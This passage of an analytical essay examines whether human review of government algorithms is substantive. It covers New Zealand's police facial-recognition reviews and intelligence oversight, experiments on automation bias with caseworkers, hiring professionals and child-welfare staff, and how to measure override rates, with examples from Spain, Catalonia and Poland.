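New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on emergent technologies* describes the panel as a reference group to which Police refer proposals "on an as-needs basis", so it can't look for problems on its own as an inspector might. Police receive the panel's advice in confidence and publish it where they can. This arrangement can stop a bad tool before officers start using it, as the road algorithm shows, but it doesn't give the panel a way to find out what officers do afterwards.

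### The facial recognition review

Police commissioned the second review from Nessa Lynch, a law academic, and Andrew Chen, a computer vision researcher. Over six months they had "unfettered access" to the relevant staff, documents and units, and they interviewed people from twelve business areas. They gave interviewees a draft to check for accuracy and declared their roles on other government advisory bodies.

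Taylor Fry's stocktake had reported that police were not using BriefCam to recognise faces, but Lynch and Chen found that police could use it to find faces in recorded footage, and had done so to a limited extent. They suggested that police might have bought the feature between the two reviews, in which case the stocktake would have been out of date within months, or that Taylor Fry had meant live footage.

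The upgraded face-matching system was not yet running, so Lynch and Chen could assess only the plan for human confirmation, not how examiners carried it out. They wanted a trained person who understood the tool's limits to be responsible for any decision based on a match. For recorded footage, they suggested that several people review the results, that accuracy be monitored, and that users be asked regularly whether they trusted the software, which is useful because too much trust can be as much of a problem as too little.

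Lynch and Chen's risk ratings are harder to apply. They called the planned matching system low risk if it used a limited set of formal photographs and had strong safeguards. But in their general framework, searches for an unknown person are high risk, particularly when the photographs come from many contexts. The search for the petrol station robber seems to fit both descriptions. They partly address this by adding that a low rating doesn't justify weaker oversight.

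Police accepted all ten recommendations from an independent expert review, as reported in New Zealand Police's *Police release findings from independent expert review of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). They published their first facial recognition policy, New Zealand Police's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (2024), in August 2024. RNZ's *NZ Police finally has facial recognition policy* (2024) found the policy strict about live footage but loose about outside oversight. The table compares the recommendations with what Police promised and some of what followed.

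| Recommendation | Police's promise in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause live face recognition | No use without wider public consultation | The 2024 policy kept the pause, except for one-off use when life is at immediate risk |
| Review how police collect and keep face images | New rules, including for images of children | In 2024 police were still working out how to delete thousands of unlawfully gathered images, according to RNZ |
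| Strengthen approval of new technology | An accountable owner and a new approval framework | Police adopted the framework, and the policy requires a senior owner for each tool |
| Oversee tools after approval | Controls and audits throughout a tool's life | The policy requires periodic internal audits and yearly statistics |
| Uphold the Treaty of Waitangi in partnership with Māori | Consultation, joint design and possible research | Police consulted Māori advisers, but the policy does not mention Māori or the Treaty |
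| Be transparent | Publish tools, assessments and a policy | Police have published all three, with exceptions for covert uses |
| State a policy on surveillance in public places | Clearer rules on capturing images and needing a warrant | The 2024 policy refers to separate instructions on public cameras |
| Set rules for other organisations' systems | Apply the same principles as for police systems | The policy bars police from using those systems' live face recognition |
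| Build an ethical data culture | Training and reminders for staff | The policy requires training before staff use face recognition |
| Watch for new technologies | A list of technologies to monitor | The expert panel has since advised on newer tools, including AI agents |

None of the ten recommendations deals specifically with the person who confirms a match. The closest is the fourth, in which Lynch and Chen recommended that Police make sure people keep using a tool as approved. They made it after hearing that police logged their use of community camera networks but might not regularly check the logs. The present procedure, with its second examiner and supervisor, requires more individual review than the recommendations did.

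### Whether anyone checked

The 2024 policy makes each tool's owner, usually the manager of the unit that uses it, responsible for human oversight, training and periodic audits. Every unit must send yearly statistics to an internal committee. Police reissued the policy in October 2025, according to New Zealand Police's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (2025). Amos adds that managers hold quarterly reviews of the face-matching team.

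Chen now helps oversee the arrangements. He joined Police after the review and, as chief adviser for technology assurance, promised to check the groups using face recognition at least once a year, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition policy for New Zealand police outlines acceptable use*. He knows the subject unusually well and may get more done inside Police than he could as an occasional adviser. But his checks are internal, so they can't count as an independent assessment of whether Police followed his recommendations.

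Police's online list of technology documents includes no audit of face matching, although it does include audits of access to number-plate cameras from 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. An unpublished audit may exist, but without a public one, outsiders can't tell how often examiners rejected every candidate, how often the second examiner disagreed with the first, or how many leads turned out to be wrong.

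Police staff may not follow the written procedure, given how they have used other tools. In August 2025, RNZ (2025) described an internal review of Auror, a private system that police use to search number-plate records. Anyone with a police email address could log in, and nobody had to give a reason for a search. Police also broke their own safeguards several times when using generative AI in investigations in 2024 and 2025, according to official documents described in *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology* (Pennington, 2026). AI translation of phone and online messages had sped up criminal investigations, which gave staff a reason to use it.

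Neither case involved face matching, which a small team controls much more tightly. The Auror review also shows that Police can find and disclose their own failings, although they decided when to look for them. Lynch was pleased when Police accepted her recommendations, but she later warned that internal policies can change with an organisation's leadership or attitudes.

Parliament could require an outside check, and a committee considered a limited one in 2026. The Policing Amendment Bill would widen police powers to collect images and other biometric information in public places. Biometric Update's *NZ Policing Bill raises MPs alarm over expanded biometric powers* reports that the committee rejected the Privacy Commissioner's calls for stronger safeguards in the law. The committee proposed a review involving the Commissioner, the police complaints authority and the Ministry of Justice,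 but only three years after the powers take effect.

### An inspector with a right to the records

The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees New Zealand's two intelligence agencies, the Security Intelligence Service and the Government Communications Security Bureau. The Inspector-General is a statutory officer who can demand the agencies' records and doesn't need them to commission a review. Brendan Horsley, who holds the post, examined how both agencies use AI. His detailed report is classified, but he published a short summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), in June.

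Horsley found that neither agency had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it to speed up work such as sorting large amounts of data for people to analyse. He concluded that they had approached AI cautiously, with policies on training, record-keeping and human review.

Horsley's evidence on what individual analysts do is less definite. He writes of an "impression" that both agencies understand that a person needs to verify the software's outputs. Even if they do, a busy analyst may still skip the check. Sorting has the same weakness as BriefCam's clips, because an analyst can't check a message that the software never shows her. It is unclear from the summary whether Horsley tested for such omissions, or whether either agency uses AI to match faces.

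He found that guidance was spread across the agencies' document systems and that some documents needed to describe risks better. He wanted one authoritative, current source for each tool. He also asked the agencies' expert advisory group to work out which uses might approach or exceed the level of risk the agencies were willing to accept. The agencies told him they were filling some of the gaps, and the group's duties include creating a central record of AI systems and a framework for assessing risk. The summary contains no formal reply from the agencies and no later check on whether they finished the work.

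Lynch and Chen may have seen nearly everything they wanted to, so a commissioned adviser doesn't necessarily get worse access than an inspector. But Police granted their access, agreed its scope and could decline to invite them back. Horsley can return without an invitation and ask for the underlying records if an agency's account seems incomplete. The agencies don't have to adopt his recommendations, but they can't end his scrutiny by letting a contract expire.

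The public learned much more from the commissioned review than from Horsley. Lynch and Chen could publish the planned length of a candidate list, the training examiners would need and the places where their findings differed from Taylor Fry's. Horsley had to leave out technical capabilities and operations, so readers must largely trust his judgement that the agencies were careful. Since finishing the classified report, he has begun discussing with both agencies how to build independent oversight into their AI tools while adoption is at an early stage. If those tools record what an analyst opened and changed, a future inspector could check whether people verify the outputs instead of relying on impressions.

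## How well people correct algorithmic advice

Good logs could show that an analyst opened a file before accepting the software's conclusion, but the analyst might still have accepted a mistake. Researchers can measure how often people follow wrong advice by running experiments in which they know which advice is wrong. Their results vary a lot. Caseworkers in Los Angeles followed wrong suggestions on questions that most of their colleagues could answer unaided, while hotline staff in Pennsylvania responded to dangerous cases whose scores were far too low, although nobody had told them the software was faulty.

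### How a review goes wrong

Even if Daniel can change any result and opens every claim, he can still follow wrong advice, as he does when he refuses Ruth because of the red 82. He can also reject correct advice. The software might recommend paying a claimant whose payslips look odd but are in order, and Daniel might still refuse her. She would lose her rent money, like Ruth, but rules about human review are mostly written to guard against wrong scores.

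He may also follow advice only when it fits a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence. If Daniel believes that cleaners hide cash earnings, he may accept "decline" for Ruth but read every payslip of an accountant with the same score. This is hard to spot in a single file because accepting a recommendation looks the same whatever the motive.

Finally, Daniel may leave the checking to the machine, reading only the claims it marks red and assuming the others are fine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on human reviewers to language models that audit software, calls missing a problem in this way an error of omission. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission.

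A heavy workload makes wrong advice more persuasive. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure increased the influence of the AI's estimate on people's final judgements. Hurried officials will probably also reject good advice less often, because accepting it is quicker, and will be tempted to look only at flagged files. I also expect stereotypes to influence their decisions more, because stereotypes are a quick substitute for reading, but an experiment on tissue samples can't test that.

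If Daniel doesn't know what went into a score of 82, he can't find the mistake in it, so he may trust it completely or stop paying attention to it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier research in which people ignored algorithms whose workings they couldn't see. The paper also suggests that an explanation can do harm if staff trust its summary of the records and stop reading the records themselves.

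Many agencies ask officials to give reasons only when they depart from the software. If Daniel needs ten minutes to write up an override but one click to accept, twelve overrides will take two hours of a day in which he has ninety claims to finish, so he will override only in glaring cases. He will then reject correct advice less often but accept wrong advice more often. He also never has to explain why he accepted "decline" for a cleaner, or why he didn't open a claim that the software had cleared, so there is no written record of selective or missing checks. Asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances would make the paperwork for accepting and overriding more even. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people who expect to account for their decisions show less automation bias, but that means accounting for acceptances as well as overrides.

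### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test with language models. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for benefits and have about four years' experience on average. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so that 53% were correct for some caseworkers and all were correct for others.

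Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the answers right, while those with suggestions averaged 70%. Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the quality of the chatbot, from 57% with chatbots that were right 53–73% of the time to 73% with those right 80–93% of the time and 76% with those right at least 96% of the time.

This was a large improvement on working alone. But a caseworker who copied every answer from the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%. The caseworkers scored about 20 points lower than that because they rejected so much correct advice. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got only 65% right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

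The same caseworkers also followed a lot of wrong advice. The table gives the share of correct answers on the 35 questions where some of them saw a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Number of questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 11 | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 20 | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, a right suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45. A chatbot would therefore have to be right more than four times out of five on such questions to help overall. On hard questions, being right about one time in six would be enough, because caseworkers without help did no better than guessing. There were only four easy questions, so the exact threshold doesn't mean much, but the pattern counts against the expectation that a reviewer will catch at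 least the obvious mistakes.

Caseworkers could not tell how good their chatbot was. The correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and how often they agreed didn't depend noticeably on the chatbot's quality. They also didn't spend extra time checking, as the typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

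The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, which made errors harder to catch because they could check the chatbot only against their memory of the rules. Daniel is in the same position when his screen shows him the score but not the payslips. The participants also helped applicants rather than deciding claims, and they covered many programmes besides food assistance. An eligibility officer who applies the same rules every day would probably catch more of the errors.

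The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy themselves, so the results still apply when a better model appears. An office that adopts a better model moves towards the high end of the accuracy range they tested, where wrong suggestions are rarer but caseworkers leave more good ones unused.

### When the advice is biased

People may be even worse at correcting a bias that runs through all of a system's advice. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran the largest test, a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

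The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who, earlier that year, had added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional saw twelve pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, knowing each person's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

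About a third of the professionals decided without advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. Both advised groups saw an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers explicitly warned the group with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

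The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those deciding alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not remove the existing nationality bias.

These effects occurred even though the professionals often rejected the software's advice. When it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Even a small influence is enough to discriminate if it always favours the same group. Suppose 1,000 women each compete with an equally good man, and biased advice changes one choice in twenty, always in the man's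 favour. Fifty women would lose jobs they would otherwise have got, even if officials often overruled the software.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. I think the evidence supports this for hiring and lending, with the reservation that participants could lose money by resisting the bias. Most would have earned more by always following the software, and the generic models had predicted performance somewhat better than the fair ones. Benefit officials have no bonus at stake, though those with a daily target have a similar reason to agree with the software.

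HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a smaller American experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers at the University of Washington asked people to pick three of five candidates for interview, first without advice and then with suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so a preference by race among them could not reflect merit. People's choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions.

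Evidence of selective adherence is hard to interpret unless a study includes a group that decides without advice. *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive policing system, found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. That could be a bias, but an officer who ignored the software would also appear to follow it whenever the two agreed. The Commission's experiment included a group without advice, and professionals who preferred men chose more men by about the same margin whether they had the fair system, the generic system or none. The software shifted everyone's choices but did not increase the influence of personal preferences.

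This is also discouraging for a government that hopes software will correct its officials' prejudices, because the officials apply their own preferences to fair and unfair advice alike.

### Hotline staff who caught the errors

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) concluded that most research found people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. One of the best counterexamples arose by accident.

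In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing a score from 1 to 20 to the child welfare hotline staff who decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the model had calculated some scores without facts such as a family's history with child welfare services. Most, but not all, of the resulting errors were small.

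De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 and compared them with what staff did. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. If staff had relied on the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been the same. When a report should have been flagged for mandatory investigation, staff were about as likely to investigate it if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as if it was correct.

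Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. The lower rate suggests they noticed some of the errors, but they still investigated most of the wrongly marked families. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since staff investigated about 45% of reports overall. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that staff corrected overestimates at all. Needing a supervisor's approval could explain some of the shortfall at the highest scores, but not at lower ones, where no approval was required.

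A weakness of Chile's ranked lists was that a family with a low score usually never reached a caseworker. On the Allegheny hotline, somebody had taken every call. Staff knew what the caller had said, which the model did not use, and they could look in the county's records for the family history that the faulty queries had recorded as zeros. They had time to do this and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who had never worked without the score, would do as well.

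A corrected score is still only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that staff were right. The outcomes of investigations are more persuasive. Among the reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15 that staff chose to investigate, social workers accepted more than half of the families whose scores were underestimated for services, compared with 15% of the others. The study is also retrospective, and the errors were not randomly assigned. But no agency could ethically have set up such a test on purpose, and the staff were trained and making real decisions about children.

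The county's results on race offer limited reassurance. After the score was introduced, investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children, which De-Arteaga and colleagues treat as no significant change. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research on the same tool which found that following its recommendations would have led to racially biased decisions, and that staff reduced the bias by overriding it. Staff with the score therefore made fairer decisions than the score alone would have produced, but probably not much fairer than those they had made without it.

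#### Trials with real children

Two randomised trials tested whether children do better when staff can see a score. In *Better Together?*, which covered 4,681 cases, workers decided which reports to investigate with or without an algorithm. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29% and reduced investigations of Black children. *Better Together?* reports that workers became better at scrutinising other information that the algorithm drew attention to, rather than just deferring to it, which is close to what a substantive review is supposed to be.

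*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, covers 4,752 child welfare referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who had a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care or gave their families services, and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Some of the fall in reports might be because some children no longer lived at home, so injuries are a better measure of harm.

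These are the most encouraging results in the field, and they concern outcomes that matter. Both trials, however, compare people who have a score with people who don't, so they show that a score can help a caseworker but not how much the caseworker improves on the score. In the chatbot experiment, which allowed both comparisons, people with good advice did much better than people without it but much worse than the advice alone.

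#### Judges

Courts have used risk scores for longer, with mixed results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports an experiment in which judges who saw the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, followed them 70% of the time. They still often decided differently, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether they did so in the right cases.

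*Man and machine* describes research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers looked at details in the case reports such as homelessness, an address in another state and aggravating circumstances. In a study of sentencing, however, departures from the algorithm's advice depended on the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. A judge who is lenient with a young offender may have a good reason that the model doesn't take into account, but it's harder to think of a good reason for race to matter.

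The sentencing study concerned felony cases in Virginia. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) adds that the tool did not produce the public safety gains its designers had expected, and takes this as a sign of how much experts' discretion can change an algorithm's effect. I don't see why the discretion must be at fault. Judges may care about things other than reoffending, and if they do, departing from the tool's advice isn't necessarily an error, even when it loses some predictive accuracy.

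### What the remedies achieve

#### Training

Official guidance usually recommends training, and there is some evidence that trained people are better at resisting wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. However, both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice, and the cadets were no more willing than the public to take right advice. The cadets were also not randomly assigned to West Point, so the gap could come from who attends the academy or from their training there.

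*Stuck on Suggestions* found that people with more professional experience relied less on the AI, and warns that this may lead them to disregard accurate advice. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

Feeling knowledgeable may even make people worse at correcting advice. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who said they were familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot's first answer was wrong. So did people who trusted chatbots, although trust helped when the answer was right. Teaching officials to be generally suspicious would probably lead them to reject good advice instead of accepting bad advice. The Allegheny staff's practice at reading a file and reaching a decision without a score was more useful.

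#### Explanations

Explanations are a popular remedy, but they have a poor record. They had no effect on the Dutch officers' trust in the software. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it. In the Commission's experiment, everyone who received advice also got a breakdown of the grades and a warning about the biased system, but the bias still affected their decisions. Because nobody received advice without a breakdown, the experiment can't show whether the breakdown helped a little or hurt.

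*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested arguments from a language model. People answered two-option questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and could revise their answers. Only some received arguments for the model's answer, and these arguments made no significant difference.

What an explanation lets a person check helps explain these results. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. Suppose the explanation for the 82 on Daniel's screen was that Ruth's record resembles those of past claimants who were overpaid. He could believe it or not, but he couldn't check it. If the explanation was instead that a single payment of $2,400 on a particular payslip put her average over the limit, he could open the payslip and see that the payment was back pay. Gosciak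 and colleagues similarly propose giving caseworkers word-for-word citations of the policy, and are now testing whether this improves accuracy.

#### Deciding before seeing the score

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before they see it. This is because an official who has already written down "grant" has to notice that the software's advice differs. But people also stick to their first answer when it's wrong. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving algorithmic advice, and New Zealand's social workers changed about 15% of their decisions in the 2016 simulation.

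*Confirmation bias* gives a better idea of the size of the trade-off because its participants recorded an answer first. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, which was right 75% of the time by itself. On average, they moved towards the model's answer by 0.80 in log-odds (where 0 means even odds) when it was wrong and by 1.51 when it was right. Someone who was undecided would therefore become 69% confident in a wrong answer and 82% confident in a right one. People could distinguish right from wrong advice to some extent, but recording an answer first was far from enough to protect them from bad advice.

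This remedy also takes more work, because the official has to read the file before getting any help. An agency that bought the software to save time has a reason to skip it.

#### More time

The pathology experiment suggests that people would be less swayed by bad advice if they weren't under time pressure. But people don't necessarily use spare time for checking. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent 37 seconds on a question whether or not they had a suggestion to verify. Extra time probably helps most when people have something useful to read, such as the Allegheny case records, and helps little when they see only a score.

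### From experiments to officials with legal duties

Study participants have no claimant waiting and no legal duty to consider each case. Officials may be more careful for that reason. They may also follow the score to protect themselves, because doing so is easier to justify if something goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a percentage from one setting is a poor guide to another.

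Taking part in a study can also change how people work. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The model suggested follow-up questions for workers and their former employers, such as what happened in a dispute with a manager, and officials could edit, delete or add questions. Each official worked on old claims, with the model in some weeks and without it in others. Six senior and quality assurance staff then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

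All eight officials called the tool useful. But it saved them an average of four seconds per claim, which was not statistically significant, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in the questions. Two officials who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed did improve, and caught up with their colleagues. The tool may therefore help weaker officials, though this evidence comes from only two people.

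The reviewers also compared the trial drafts with the questions officials had sent when the claims were live. Surprisingly, they preferred the drafts officials wrote without the model 56% of the time and the original questions 26% of the time. The volunteers may have been better than average, or they may have worked harder because they were being watched. They also had no backlog. Officials in an experiment can do noticeably better work than the same agency does on an ordinary day, so studies of this kind may overstate how well human review works.

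Habits also change after a study ends. Los Angeles caseworkers used their chatbot on the job in a 14-week pilot, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* notes that people tended to use it less over time. Experiments contain far more errors than a working system should, and caseworkers who failed to notice that a chatbot was wrong on nearly half the questions are unlikely to spot one bad score in two hundred.

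Officials can also react in ways that no experiment offers them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites fieldwork in a large police department and a criminal court where professionals resisted the tools and their discretion moved to less visible parts of the work. For instance, an official who dislikes a score might enter the facts differently to get a better one. The records would then show that she agreed with the software, although she had overruled it.

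The people in these studies were mostly American, with some Italians, Germans and Dutch police officers. New Zealand's 2016 simulation had no agreed right answers, and the test of Chile's sick-leave network did not show auditors a wrong recommendation to see how they would respond.

The relevant field experiment nearest to Chile took place in Peru. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with the national environmental enforcement agency, which randomly gave its analysts lists of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. Replacing the managers reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, so their discretion evidently had some value. But the experiment removed that discretion altogether rather than asking managers to review the algorithm's lists and fix the bad ones, which is the job that New Zealand and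 Chile give their officials.

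## How to measure whether review is substantive

The override rate is the easiest measure of human review, but it is easy to misread because it combines the mistakes officials corrected with the good advice they rejected. Green complains that policies condemn rubber-stamping but give no standard for deciding whether a particular form of oversight is meaningful. Counting the two kinds of override separately would help provide such a standard.

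### The arithmetic of overriding

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the chance that a reviewer overrides a wrong output, and f the chance that the reviewer overrides a right one. If the decision is yes or no, overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer, so

override rate = ed + (1 − e)f

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The final error rate consists of the errors the reviewer missed plus the errors the reviewer introduced. Without a reviewer it would simply be e. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if

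ed > (1 − e)f

Suppose the software handles 1,000 claims like Ruth's and gets 100 of them wrong. The table compares two reviewers.

| | No reviewer | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, out of 100 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Right outputs overridden, out of 900 | 0 | 18 | 43 |
| Override rate | 0% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Errors remaining | 100 | 88 | 138 |

Reviewer A overrides 30% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones. Reviewer B overrides about 5% of each, which is no better than choosing outputs at random. A manager who saw only the overall override rate couldn't tell the two reviewers apart, even though the agency would make fewer mistakes without B's review.

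The override rate is more useful when e is also known, because together they limit how good the review can be. A reviewer who overrides 48 outputs can't correct more than 48 errors, so d can't be higher than the override rate divided by e. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative models to build and test software, concludes that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. That is slightly too strong, since a person could read every file and still miss every error, but the claimants would be no better off than with no review.

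The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to reduce errors. When 10% of outputs are wrong, d must be more than 9 times f for review to help, and when 1% are wrong, it must be more than 99 times f. Reviewer A's d is 15 times f. If an upgrade cut the software's errors from 100 to 10 and A's d and f stayed the same, A would correct three errors and introduce about 20, leaving about 27 instead of 10. A might learn to override less often, but the agency would have to measure d and f again to find out.

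Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe oversight as signal detection, in which an observer has to pick out a signal from background noise. In those terms, d is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The usual summary of how well someone distinguishes the two is

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Reviewer A scores about 1.5 and B about 0.02, where zero means no ability to tell right from wrong outputs.

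Sensitivity can mislead too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, explains its measures using a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. Those rates give a sensitivity of about 2.1, well above A's, but a reviewer with them would overturn 522 of the 900 correct outputs in the example and leave 523 errors in total. An agency should therefore publish d and f themselves.

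It should also calculate them separately for recommendations to grant and to refuse. Otherwise, a reviewer who corrected many wrong payments could appear successful while missing every wrongful refusal. Even separate figures count a refusal that costs someone a week's rent the same as one that costs $5, so an agency may also want to report the money involved.

These measures assess results, whereas substantive review is about what the official does. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises EU institutions on privacy, calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Reviewer B fails by that definition. But B may have weighed every case conscientiously and been bad at it, so a low d doesn't prove that B never looked. It is a reason to check whether B had the payslips, enough time and proper training.

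### Override rates in Spain, Catalonia and Poland

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form and a system called VioGén rates the risk of further violence at one of five levels. Officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. That implies an override rate of about 5%. The 95% figure also appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that the consultancy began on its own initiative with a women's foundation. The audit probably did not measure the figure separately.

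Martínez Garay (2025) explains in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that officers may raise the risk level but not lower it, so the 5% covers only increases. If the software rates a case too high, d is zero however carefully the officer reads the file. The 5% figure also predates 2019, when the software began raising some levels automatically if a separate scale indicated a high risk of homicide. Officers may have had less reason to intervene since then.

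It is also unclear what would count as a wrong output. Martínez Garay's report, which a human rights organisation commissioned and helped to fund, re-examines a 2016 study of 407 cases. The software found some risk in 196 of them, and 17 of these led to a new report of violence within three months. It found no apparent risk in the other 211, and three of these led to a new report.

If any risk level above the lowest counts as a prediction of a new report, the software was wrong in 182 cases, so e is 45%. If only the missed cases count as errors, it was wrong in three, and e is under 1%. Neither figure is satisfactory, because police protection may have prevented some of the predicted violence, some women may have suffered violence without reporting it, and a "low" risk rating did not mean that violence would happen. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed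 her* (2024) reported that the Spanish government had released no comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit. Outsiders therefore have little hope of determining e.

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate risks including the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Staff enter up to 43 risk factors, and about a hundred "validators" decide whether the resulting risk level fits the information. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, the official in charge of rehabilitation, as saying that the validators agreed with the software "in 95% of cases, if not more". The article is undated, but Camps was probably speaking in about 2020, because it places RisCanvi's launch eleven years earlier and Catalonia introduced the system in 2009.

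He estimated the override rate at 5% or less, but this wasn't a published count. The estimate covers overrides of the risk level, not the later decision about the prisoner, which may go against the software. It also excludes prisoners without a current assessment. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025), 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no current assessment.

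*Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by Dribia Data Research commissioned by the Catalan government, lets us estimate an upper limit for d. It followed prisoners released in 2015 and found that about 7% reoffended violently. The full version of RisCanvi had rated 72% of these people below high risk, and had rated 10% of those who did not reoffend violently as high risk. If "high" counts as a yes and anything else as a no, about 14% of the ratings were wrong. Validators who overrode 5% of the ratings could therefore have corrected at most about a third of the errors, even if every override was right. This limit is rough because the audit and Camps's estimate cover different groups of cases, but it is more informative than the 95% alone.

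Poland's experience suggests that a low override rate can be a poor sign that staff agree with the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored every answer from 0 to 8, according to the digital rights publication GISWatch. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third.

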